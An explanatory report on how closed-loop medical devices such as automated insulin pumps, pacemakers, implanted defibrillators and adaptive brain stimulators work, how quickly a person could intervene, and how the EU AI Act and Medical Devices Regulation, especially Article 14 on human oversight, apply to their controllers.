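# Human oversight of AI in closed-loop medical devices

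## How closed-loop devices work and when a person can act on them

A closed-loop medical device repeatedly measures a state of the body and adjusts treatment in response, without waiting for a person. Automated insulin delivery is a common example. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin reads the glucose level in the fluid between the cells. It sends the reading to the controller, the software that turns measurements into treatment decisions, and the controller sets the rate at which a small pump infuses insulin. The next reading shows how the body has responded, and the controller adjusts the rate again. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of the technology, puts the interval between adjustments at 5 to 10 minutes.

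Closed loops in other fields have the same parts. *The complexity of safety*, which applies systems engineering to radiation treatment, lists a sensor, a controller that compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator that carries out the correction. An insulin pump is an actuator, as is the pacemaker circuit that sends electrical pulses into the heart. Some loops in medical devices regulate only the machine. For example, a ventilator may hold the oxygen content of its gas at a value the clinician has set. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* separates these from physiological loops, in which the controller receives measurements of the patient and regulates the patient's body. Pacemakers, implantable defibrillators, insulin systems and adaptive brain stimulators all use physiological loops.

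The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the AI systems it treats as high-risk. This requirement is awkward to apply to closed-loop devices, because they are meant to deliver each dose or pulse without anyone having to approve it. Many of these devices run on rules or equations written by engineers and may not legally count as AI. They still provide the best available evidence about oversight, because patients have lived with them for decades.

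### Four kinds of controller

The simplest controllers follow fixed rules. Świerżyńska, Oręziak and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Responsive Cardiac Pacing*, describe how a pacemaker records the electrical signal inside the heart, times the interval since the last natural or paced beat, and sends an impulse when its programmed settings require one. Some insulin systems use fuzzy logic, a more elaborate set of rules that imitates the reasoning of experienced diabetes clinicians.

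A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) works from the error, meaning the gap between the measured value and the target. In its textbook form the output is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where *e* is the error and the three constants *K* set how strongly each term counts. For insulin, the proportional term reflects how far glucose is from the target now, the integral term how far and how long it has been off, and the derivative term how fast it is moving. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review from September 2026, credits PID with transparency and robustness. Its weakness is that it reacts only once glucose has already left the target, which is often too late after a meal.

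Model predictive control is designed to adjust insulin before glucose moves off target. The controller uses a mathematical model of the body to forecast glucose levels. As *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* explains, the forecast uses recent sensor readings and the insulin already given, and allows for slow absorption and the time of day. The controller adjusts the dose to fit the forecast, then repeats the calculation when new readings arrive.

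A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. Nobody wrote the rule that produced a given dose, so a person checking the dose has less to check it against. In 2024, learned control was still mostly a prospect for commercial insulin systems. *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*, a review from that year, found that the products on sale used fuzzy logic, PID and model predictive control, and it listed machine learning under future potential. It also notes that manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms private. The doctor who prescribes a device may therefore be unable to inspect its equations, even if they are transparent in principle.

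### Partly and fully closed loops

Most insulin systems only partly close the loop. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, counted six clinically approved systems and classed all of them as hybrid, meaning that the controller adjusts insulin between meals and overnight but the user has to announce meals. Insulin infused under the skin takes time to reach the blood, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds late. Users of one approved system, the iLet, have to announce meals but don't have to count carbohydrates. Some open-source systems, which users assemble themselves, can run without any announcements.

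Many pacemakers speed up the heart when the patient exercises. They commonly detect exercise with an accelerometer, a motion sensor inside the implant, so the patient does not have to report it. Świerżyńska and colleagues note that the sensor can mistake a ride on a horse or over a bumpy road for exertion. The patient knows the difference but has no routine way to tell the device.

Hospital systems span the range in between. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a 2026 review of machines that dose blood-pressure drugs, describes increasing levels of automation. The software may only advise, or it may propose a dose for a clinician to confirm. At the highest level, it doses by itself, but the clinician keeps an emergency override that can cancel or stop the controller's commands.

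### Time to harm

An override is only useful if somebody can reach it in time. A person can prevent harm when

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

where time to harm is the interval between a wrong action by the device and injury to the patient. A wrong action can also be a failure to act. The right-hand side of the inequality runs from seconds to hours, depending on the device.

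If a pacemaker wrongly withholds its pulses from a patient whose heart produces no beats of its own, the patient has no realistic way to override it. *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope* (van Dijk, van Rossum and Thijs, 2020) reviews what happens when the heart stops suddenly. Blood pressure can halve within 3 seconds of the last beat, and loss of consciousness begins at about 8 seconds. People typically notice nothing for the first 3 or 4 seconds, which leaves 4 or 5 seconds to understand the problem and act, about enough time to lie down. These figures come from research on fainting rather than on failed pacemakers, and a patient with some natural rhythm would have longer.

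An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms and stops them with a burst of rapid pacing or a shock. It waits before treating because many fast rhythms end by themselves. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a heart beating 200 times per minute, or once every 300 milliseconds. A device that requires 30 fast beats out of 40 may begin treatment after 30 × 0.3 = 9 seconds. If it delivers a shock, it must also charge a capacitor, which took a median of 3.3 seconds in one trial the paper cites, bringing the total to about 12 seconds. Defibrillators that sit under the skin, with no wire inside the heart, are slower. *Early Experience with the Subcutaneous ICD* gives a mean of 17.5 seconds to therapy. *Post-induction residual time* (Lopez, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026), a series of ten patients,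 reports one deliberately induced test episode that lasted 21.6 seconds, though spontaneous episodes were about 3 seconds shorter on average.

The patient has no chance to intervene during any of this waiting. In ventricular fibrillation the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, so the patient may well be unconscious before the shock arrives. If the device has misread a harmless rhythm, the patient would have to recognise the mistake and stop the shock within the same dozen seconds. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) reports inappropriate shocks in 1.73% of patients a year for devices with a wire through a vein and 2.6% for those under the skin. It also cites an autopsy study of sudden deaths in which 6.4% of the deaths among defibrillator patients followed the opposite error, a failure to treat fibrillation.

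Without the implant, a person in fibrillation depends on a bystander or ambulance crew with an external defibrillator, which takes minutes. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, followed 3,723 people in the Netherlands who collapsed with fibrillation in front of a witness. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of cases when it came within 6 minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% when it came more than 16 minutes after the call. Each additional minute of delay was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive. Making the implant wait for a person's approval would defeat most of its purpose.

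Insulin acts far more slowly. *Duration of nocturnal hypoglycemia before seizures* (Buckingham, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) describes four young people who had a seizure at night while wearing a glucose sensor. None had a closed-loop system, but the cases show how long the body tolerates too much insulin. The sensors had recorded low glucose, at or below about 60 mg/dl, for 2.25 to 4 hours before the seizure. Sensor readings can trail blood glucose by up to 18 minutes, which is short compared with those hours. Four cases gathered by informal request cannot establish a minimum time, and other harms can occur before a seizure. In the daytime, for example, a rapid fall in glucose can quickly make someone unfit to drive. Still, a person who knows that their glucose is low usually has time to eat sugar or stop the pump.

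Adaptive brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease can act very quickly, but the harm they can cause is less immediate. Electrodes deep in the brain deliver pulses that ease symptoms, and a controller varies their strength according to the brain's own electrical activity. *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* describes a fast version that responds in less than a second. The controller estimates the signal every 100 milliseconds, waits 200 to 500 milliseconds after it crosses a threshold, and then changes the stimulation over about 250 milliseconds. The slow version that Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* takes 2.5 minutes to raise the stimulation and 5 minutes to lower it. Nobody could approve the fast adjustments one by one, and even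 the slow ones depend on a signal the patient cannot feel. But the patient can feel the effects of the adjustments. Stanslaski and colleagues mention tingling when the strength changes quickly, and a return of symptoms in an earlier study that let stimulation fall to zero. These problems are less urgent than a stopped heart and can wait for a change of settings.

### When the patient cannot respond

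All these comparisons assume that someone is awake and able to act. One of Buckingham's four patients, a 17-year-old, had a sensor whose alarm sounded for 2 hours and 15 minutes before her seizure without waking her. She wore the receiver at her waist under a thick cover, and her parents could not hear it from inside the room until they lifted the cover. In an experiment that Buckingham and colleagues cite, only 1 of 16 people with type 1 diabetes woke when researchers lowered their glucose during sleep, compared with 10 of 16 healthy volunteers. Persistent alarms do help. Children in an earlier study by some of the same researchers woke to only 29% of individual alarms, but repeated alarms woke them in all 11 episodes when their glucose was actually low.

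People may also fail to notice low glucose while awake. *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes* followed people who have trouble sensing low glucose, and 27 of their 35 episodes produced no symptoms. The proportion without symptoms was the same during the day and at night.

Someone else always has to oversee a small child's device. *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* lists one insulin system licensed for children from age two, who cannot read an alarm or announce a meal. A parent has to do both, often from another room. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* reports that night-time lows lasted 81 minutes on average in a large monitoring study of children and adults, and that patients, families and caregivers did not notice almost half of such events. Many people slept through lows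 that lasted long enough for someone to act.

### Four moments at which a person can act

If people often cannot intervene while the device is working, they have to do more before and after. Their earliest chance is during design, when engineers choose the controller, the largest dose it may give, how often it may change the dose, and what happens when a sensor drops out. The dose limit they choose takes effect later, when no one may be present.

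EU law adds an outside check at this stage. The Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Manufacturers of most class I products declare their own compliance. For the higher classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation before the device may go on sale, and continues to audit the manufacturer afterwards. Pacemakers and implantable defibrillators fall into class III, as active implants generally do. So do closed-loop systems with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device treats the patient.

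In the next stage, a clinician decides whether to prescribe the device and adjusts its settings for the patient. On a pacemaker, these settings include the highest rate the exercise sensor can trigger and how quickly the rate rises and falls. On an adaptive brain stimulator, they include the upper and lower limits of stimulation.

The evidence that settings matter is strongest for defibrillators. The MADIT-RIT trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to conventional programming, a higher heart-rate threshold for treatment, or longer delays before treatment, of up to 60 seconds for the slower of the fast rhythms. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that, compared with conventional settings, inappropriate shocks occurred at about a fifth of the rate (hazard ratio 0.21) and deaths from any cause at less than half the rate (hazard ratio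 0.45). Clinicians achieved this by changing a few settings in advance, without anyone intervening during an episode.

While the device is running, a person can give the controller information it lacks, such as that the patient is about to eat, or override it. How much this helps depends on how quickly harm would occur and whether anyone is awake and within reach. An anaesthetist at the bedside has a good chance of intervening in time, but a patient at home with a defibrillator has almost none.

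People can review the device's records afterwards, which is too late to prevent the harm already done but can change the settings for the same patient and for others. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in their *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the recommended defibrillator settings after reports of bad outcomes in patients whose devices followed the earlier advice. They note that such reports are biased, because a patient spared an unnecessary shock never learns of it, while a device that fails to treat a lethal rhythm leaves a detailed record. Reviewers who read only about the failures would shorten the delays before treatment again and bring back the unnecessary shocks, so Stiles and colleagues gave randomised trials and large registries more weight than individual cases.

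### In the loop and on the loop

Writing on AI oversight has specific terms for these arrangements. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines a human in the loop as one who takes an active part in the system's operating cycle, and a human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without direct human input. A human in command makes higher-level decisions about how the system should work. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI named the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches as ways to secure proper oversight, according to AIwire's *EU Promotes 'Human-Centric' AI* (2019).

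The labels are less precise than they look. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, adds "after the loop" for review once a military operation is over, and says that people who use these phrases often fail to specify which loop they mean. With medical devices, the right label depends on both the time of day and the loop in question. A woman with a hybrid insulin system is in the loop at lunch, when she enters her carbohydrates, and on the loop in the afternoon, when she glances at her readings. While she sleeps, she is out of the loop unless the alarm wakes her. Her clinic, which reviews the records every few months and changes the settings, is also in a loop, but a much slower one than the loop that sets her dose.

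## When the EU AI Act applies to a closed-loop device

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires human oversight of a closed-loop device only if the device's controller meets the Act's definition of an AI system and is classified as high-risk. This requirement applies from August 2028, but most device models on sale by then will be exempt, and it may be narrowed before it takes effect. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) applies whether or not the AI Act does.

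### Is the controller an AI system?

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence the physical world. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that lawmakers did not change this definition when they revised the Act in July 2026.

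Nearly every closed-loop controller meets most of the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only some reasonable independence of action for autonomy, even if the system needs input from a person. A hybrid insulin system that waits for its user to announce lunch therefore counts as autonomous. Adaptiveness is optional and means self-learning, which may cause the same input to produce a different output later. An "adaptive" brain stimulator that varies its pulses by a fixed rule is not adaptive in this sense, but that alone would not keep it outside the Act.

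A closed-loop controller counts as an AI system under the Act only if it infers. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". To judge whether a system infers, the Commission looks mainly at how developers built it. The system infers if they used machine learning or a technique that reasons from encoded knowledge.

Learned controllers clearly count as AI systems, because the guidelines include every common form of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. A controller still counts if the manufacturer freezes it before sale, because the inference took place during development.

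A simple pacemaker clearly falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system because only natural persons define its rules. Engineers wrote the timing rule, and a doctor sets the interval.

PID controllers probably fall outside the Act as well, at least when engineers choose the three constants themselves. If developers instead fitted the constants to patient data by ordinary regression, the guidelines still lean towards exclusion. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the Commission treats such established methods as only basic data processing. That reasoning would not cover a neural network that keeps retuning the constants, because that part of the controller has learned from data.

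Model predictive control is harder to classify. The controller chooses the dose that minimises a cost function, which rises as forecast glucose strays from the target. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, and give optimising a cost function as an example of an AI system's objective. But they also exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up traditional optimisation methods. A manufacturer could also argue that its controller is not AI because its engineers wrote the body model, the cost function and the limits, and the pump merely repeats their calculation every few minutes.

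Both readings are defensible. The case for exclusion is stronger when engineers took the model of the body from published physiology and locked it before sale, and weaker when they trained it on patients' records or when the controller relearns it from each user's readings. The question affects insulin systems already in use.

Fuzzy logic produces an odder result, because on one reading a pump that follows a transparent set of clinical rules counts as AI but one that uses a PID equation does not. One of the Commission's main examples of knowledge-based AI is the early expert system for medical diagnosis, which encoded doctors' knowledge and drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. A fuzzy controller does something similar with glucose readings. However, people wrote all its rules, and recital 12 excludes systems on that ground.

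The guidelines cannot settle these cases because they are not binding, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. In the meantime, each manufacturer has to classify its own controller, and a manufacturer that concludes its controller is not AI avoids the high-risk requirements.

### Rule 22 and the notified body

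A controller that counts as AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if two conditions hold. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which include the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body before sale.

Closed-loop devices meet the second condition because of Rule 22 in Annex VIII of the MDR. The rule puts active therapeutic devices, which treat patients and run on a power source, in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. In an insulin system, the diagnostic function is the glucose measurement that sets the dose. Implanted brain stimulators and pacemakers are in class III anyway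 because they are active implants.

Rule 22 applies regardless of how the controller calculates. An insulin system that uses a PID equation and one that uses a neural network are both class III devices that a notified body must examine, but only the second is clearly AI. A high class under device law is therefore not evidence that a device contains AI.

Manufacturers can do little to avoid the second condition. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that device law requires a notified body for everything except basic class I products, and that the manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure does not change the AI classification. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as its use of radio frequencies. This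 does not exempt a wireless insulin pump, which needs a notified body because of the risk to the patient.

### Separate software and built-in controllers

The first condition works differently for software that is itself a medical device and for software inside one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a product in its own right if its maker sells it independently, gives it its own intended purpose, and must comply directly with one of the listed laws. An app that reads one company's glucose sensor and controls another company's pump would meet these criteria. The MDR places software that drives another device in the same class as that device. If such an app uses AI, it is high-risk whether or not it is a safety component.

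A controller built into a pump is normally a component, so it must meet the definition of a safety component to be high-risk. The line between a component and a product in its own right is not sharp, because the Commission's draft also treats software as a component if its maker intends it to be part of a regulated product, even when customers can buy it separately. How the software is delivered makes no difference, so a pump sold with a PID controller could later contain a high-risk AI system if an update installs a learned controller.

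The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, amended the test in July 2026. Under the new Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience, user assistance and similar functions, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

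The maker of an insulin system could describe its controller as automation that spares people the work of adjusting their own doses. Since manufacturers define the intended purpose in their instructions and marketing, that description might keep the controller from meeting the purpose test. It would not affect the failure test, because a controller that misses a fall in glucose and keeps infusing insulin can cause a seizure.

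The draft guidelines include a close parallel, a household gas appliance. An AI system that optimises combustion to save energy is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. A system that schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a malfunction is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, timing errors and gradual drift as failures, and it treats blocking a protective response as endangerment. A defibrillator's learned rhythm detector would closely match that description if it failed to recognise fibrillation.

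The Act will almost always cover learned software that directly sets a dose or a pulse. Its coverage of smaller learned parts is less certain. Software that arranges old readings into charts for the clinic might not be covered, unless clinicians use the charts to change the pump's settings. A meal detector that reminds the user to tell the system about dinner might be covered, because a user who relies on the reminder may go hours without enough insulin when it fails.

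Manufacturers might also argue that a learned controller can't endanger anyone if engineers set a maximum dose. The Commission does require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but a maximum dose only guards against too much insulin, and the controller could still give too little.

The European Commission's draft, published on 19 May 2026, has no medical example to settle such cases, although the Commission leaves room for guidance on particular sectors. The draft came out two months before the new definition became law, but the explanation in recital 7 of the July regulation closely follows its wording. It is still a draft, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026), a post by a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that a final version was expected by the end of the year.

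Some devices may also become high-risk through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. Osborne Clarke point out that the draft treats heart and brain recordings as biometric data, and that using such data to sort people into health categories can be a high-risk use. A stimulator that only adjusts its pulses to a brain signal does not obviously sort anyone, but the maker of one that also graded the stage of a patient's Parkinson's disease would have to consider Annex III, where the rules apply eight months earlier.

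### August 2028 and the devices already on sale

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The July regulation moved the date to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Article 6(1) and set 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council said they changed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

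The amended Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the device already undergoes under the MDR, so manufacturers will not face a separate approval. Notified bodies for medical devices may carry out the combined assessment if authorities have verified their competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the starting date in August 2028 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, this exemption covers the whole type and model, including units not yet built. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a pump with a learned controller in June 2028, it can still sell identical pumps in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor whose first unit reaches the market in September 2028 has to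 meet them from the start. Companies developing a learned controller therefore have an incentive to sell one unit before the starting date.

It is less clear how much a company can then change. Recital 39 refers both to a design that "remains unchanged" and to a "significant change", so the status of small updates is uncertain. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the manufacturer had not planned in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older devices, which never had an AI Act assessment where changes could be planned. Correcting a typing error on the pump's screen should not count as significant. Retraining the network that sets the dose looks significant, but a manufacturer that retrains it every few months on similar data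 will have grounds to argue otherwise.

This protection has one exception. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. The provider is in practice the manufacturer, and the deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, outside purely personal use. An anaesthesia controller made for public hospitals might fall under this deadline, but the Act does not define "public authority", and whether every public hospital counts as one may depend on national law. An insulin pump worn at home is much less likely to fall under it.

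### The power to limit the oversight duty

Before the rules start to apply, the Commission can also use the new Article 2(13) to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products such as medical devices. Those articles include Article 14, on human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains most of the deployer's duties.

The Commission can limit a requirement of the Act only if device law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that requirement, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection under the Act. It must do so through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, adopted by 2 August 2027. Each delegated act must specify the AI systems and requirements concerned, so the Commission could treat an implanted defibrillator differently from a ventilator at a hospital bedside. Parliament or the Council can block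 a delegated act by objecting within three months.

The first condition is hard to apply to human oversight because the MDR does not expressly require it. Annex I does contain related duties. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Devices that monitor clinical parameters need suitable alarms for situations that could lead to death or serious deterioration, and devices that deliver energy or substances need a means of preventing or signalling a dangerous amount. None of these provisions requires that a named person be able to understand what a controller is doing and stop it.

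Article 14 might still be limited even though the MDR has no equivalent requirement, because Article 2(13) compares levels of protection, and two laws may reach the same level by different means. For a defibrillator that has to act within about 12 seconds, a duty to design out dangerous behaviour may protect the patient better than a button nobody can press in time. The argument is weaker for an insulin pump, because a person who is awake and warned often has time to stop it. A limitation covering all closed-loop devices would be hard to justify on this basis.

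### The proposal to take devices out of the Act

While the Commission works on delegated acts, Parliament and the Council are considering a larger change. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and the related law on diagnostic tests (COM(2025) 1023). The proposal would move both laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I. AI systems in Section B products can still be high-risk, but the Act's oversight duty and almost all its other requirements do not apply to them directly. Any equivalent duty would have to come through device law.

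Parliament also tried to do this in the negotiations on the July regulation. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) describes its March position, which would have moved every law in Section A to Section B. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council wanted to keep parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the compromise of 7 May, which gave machinery a full exemption from direct application and gave medical devices the narrower mechanism that became Article 2(13). COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission had proposed almost five months before that compromise, could still give devices an exemption like the one for machinery.

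Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The plenary vote is due in the session of 14 to 17 December, according to the Romanian news site Calea Europeană (*PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). Negotiations with the Council can begin after that vote. Until the two institutions agree, medical devices stay in Section A and the August 2028 date stands.

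The industry bases its case on the scrutiny that notified bodies already give its products. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, which supports Parliament's omnibus position, the trade association MedTech Europe describes clear criteria for notified bodies and legal certainty for manufacturers as compatible with robust checks throughout a product's life. Health commissioner Olivér Várhelyi, quoted in Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate*, also promises that putting all the AI rules into device law will bring more clarity and coherence.

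This argument has some force because delays can harm patients. In October 2024, the European Parliament linked problems in applying the current device rules to shortages of medical devices. If overlapping requirements delayed a better insulin controller by a year, people would have worse glucose control during that year. An oversight rule written for AI in general may also suit an implant badly, and specialists in device safety could write a better one.

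The German Medical Association is among the critics of the change. The Standing Committee of European Doctors has also pressed lawmakers over the wider digital package, calling for "credibility of digital regulations in Europe" in a February submission cited in *Medical AI at Risk*, a brief for Health Action International (van Kolfschooten, 2026).

Recital 37 of the July regulation contains one of the best arguments for keeping devices under the Act. In it, the European Parliament and Council state that the AI requirements address risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and that they complement product safety laws without duplicating them. If the lawmakers are right, removing the requirements would remove some protection as well as paperwork. Where paperwork does overlap, the Act already lets manufacturers build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality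 management.

The industry's argument relies on the strength of device law, but other parts of the proposal would relax some of that law's checks. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal would lower the risk class of some software and active implantable devices and reduce surveillance audits to once every two years. A closed-loop device that moved from class III to class IIb would still need a notified body.

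Much therefore depends on what replaces the AI requirements. For machinery, the July regulation requires the Commission to add the relevant ones to machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028, to avoid a gap. The public health committee wants the Commission to propose tailored rules for AI medical devices through delegated acts. According to Calea Europeană, its members also want healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and on human oversight of high-risk devices. Rules for institutions would suit an anaesthesia machine in an operating theatre, but it is less clear how they would help someone asleep at home with an insulin pump.

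## What Article 14 requires when nobody can intervene in time

Article 14 of the AI Act may require that someone be able to stop a high-risk system's wrong action before it causes harm, although it does not require a person to approve everything the system does. An implanted defibrillator could not meet such a requirement, because it treats an unconscious patient within about 12 seconds. Whether Article 14 requires this depends on whether the words "effectively overseen" outweigh the words "as appropriate and proportionate". No court has had to decide, because the rule does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

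### The wording of Article 14

Lawmakers did not change Article 14 when they revised the Act in July 2026, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use", which for an implant lasts years. The paragraph mentions interface tools but does not specify how often anyone must look at the system or how quickly they must be able to act.

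Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management (Article 9) and accuracy and robustness (Article 15).

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify them before sale for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

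The requirement that oversight be "commensurate" is awkward to apply to closed-loop devices. A dangerous, highly autonomous device seems to need more oversight than a simple one, but its autonomy also limits what people can usefully do. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists this conflict among the problems organisations have to resolve themselves.

Under paragraph 4, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. No such rule exists for medical devices, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to require advance approval for them.

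### Five abilities and one defibrillator

Suppose a manufacturer builds an implanted defibrillator that uses a neural network to tell fibrillation from harmless fast rhythms. The network was trained on recorded heart signals and does not keep learning after the device is sold. The device also contains an older detector that follows fixed rules. The defibrillator sends recordings to a clinic, where staff can review them and change its settings.

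**Understanding and monitoring (a).** The overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and be able to monitor it for anomalies. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 13 helps with this by requiring the instructions to state the accuracy the provider found in testing, the foreseeable circumstances that create risks and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The manufacturer could report how often the network missed fibrillation and how often it mistook a harmless rhythm for it, with separate figures for patients who were rare in the training data. It could also alert the clinic when the two detectors begin to disagree more often.

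No arrangement would let a person usefully monitor the network's decisions in real time. Even if the implant transmitted its signal live, a technician who spotted a mistake after 5 seconds would have about 7 seconds left to confirm it and send a command.

**Awareness of automation bias (b).** Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act emphasises this risk for systems that inform or advise people, and the detector doesn't advise anyone before a shock. The bias could still arise later, when a clinician opens a recording that the device has labelled as fibrillation. To reduce it, the manufacturer could hide the label until the clinician has judged the raw signal.

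A warning in the manual would probably achieve less, but a regulator might struggle to prove the warning inadequate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that proving bias often requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which may be impossible. This is easier in cardiology because other experts can reread the stored signal. Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the causes of the bias do not match the Act's division of duties. With the defibrillator, for example, the manufacturer designs the screen but the clinic decides how many recordings each person has to read.

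**Interpreting the output (c).** A clinician could interpret a recording that includes the heart signal, the network's confidence and what the older detector would have done, but the patient has no such help when a shock arrives. Wrongly withholding a shock is the more dangerous error and produces no visible output, so the recordings must include untreated fast rhythms as well as delivered shocks.

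Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to override it. Before an episode, the clinic could switch off the network for a patient whose signal it tends to misread, but nobody can reverse a shock once the device has delivered it.

The manufacturer could make the implant vibrate before a shock and give the patient a button to hold it off. This might prevent some unnecessary shocks while the patient is awake. But a frightened patient might press the button during a dangerous rhythm that had not yet caused a blackout. If the implant missed a fibrillation, the button would not help, because the patient would already be unconscious.

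**Stopping the system in a safe state (e).** The Act requires a way to stop the AI system, which in this device is the network. Switching off the whole defibrillator would be unsafe for someone at risk of fibrillation, but a stop command could disable only the network and hand control to the older detector, so that the patient stays protected. Article 15 mentions backup plans of this kind as a way to make systems robust. A manufacturer that left out the older detector would need another safe fallback mode.

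The clinic would thus have all five abilities before and after an episode, but almost none of them during one.

### The strict reading

On the strict reading of Article 14, the overseer must be able to intervene during an episode, not only before and after it. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight without qualification, and "as appropriate and proportionate" appears only in paragraph 4. Proportionality could then affect how an override works, but the device would still need one. The phrase "in any particular situation" supports this reading, since it suggests that the overseer must be able to deal with an episode as it happens.

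Two recent papers come close to this position. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), on enforcing oversight through contracts, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies human roles in AI systems, likewise holds that an overseer must be able to intervene but need not take part in every decision. Neither specifies how fast the intervention must be, but an override that works only after the patient is harmed would hardly satisfy either description.

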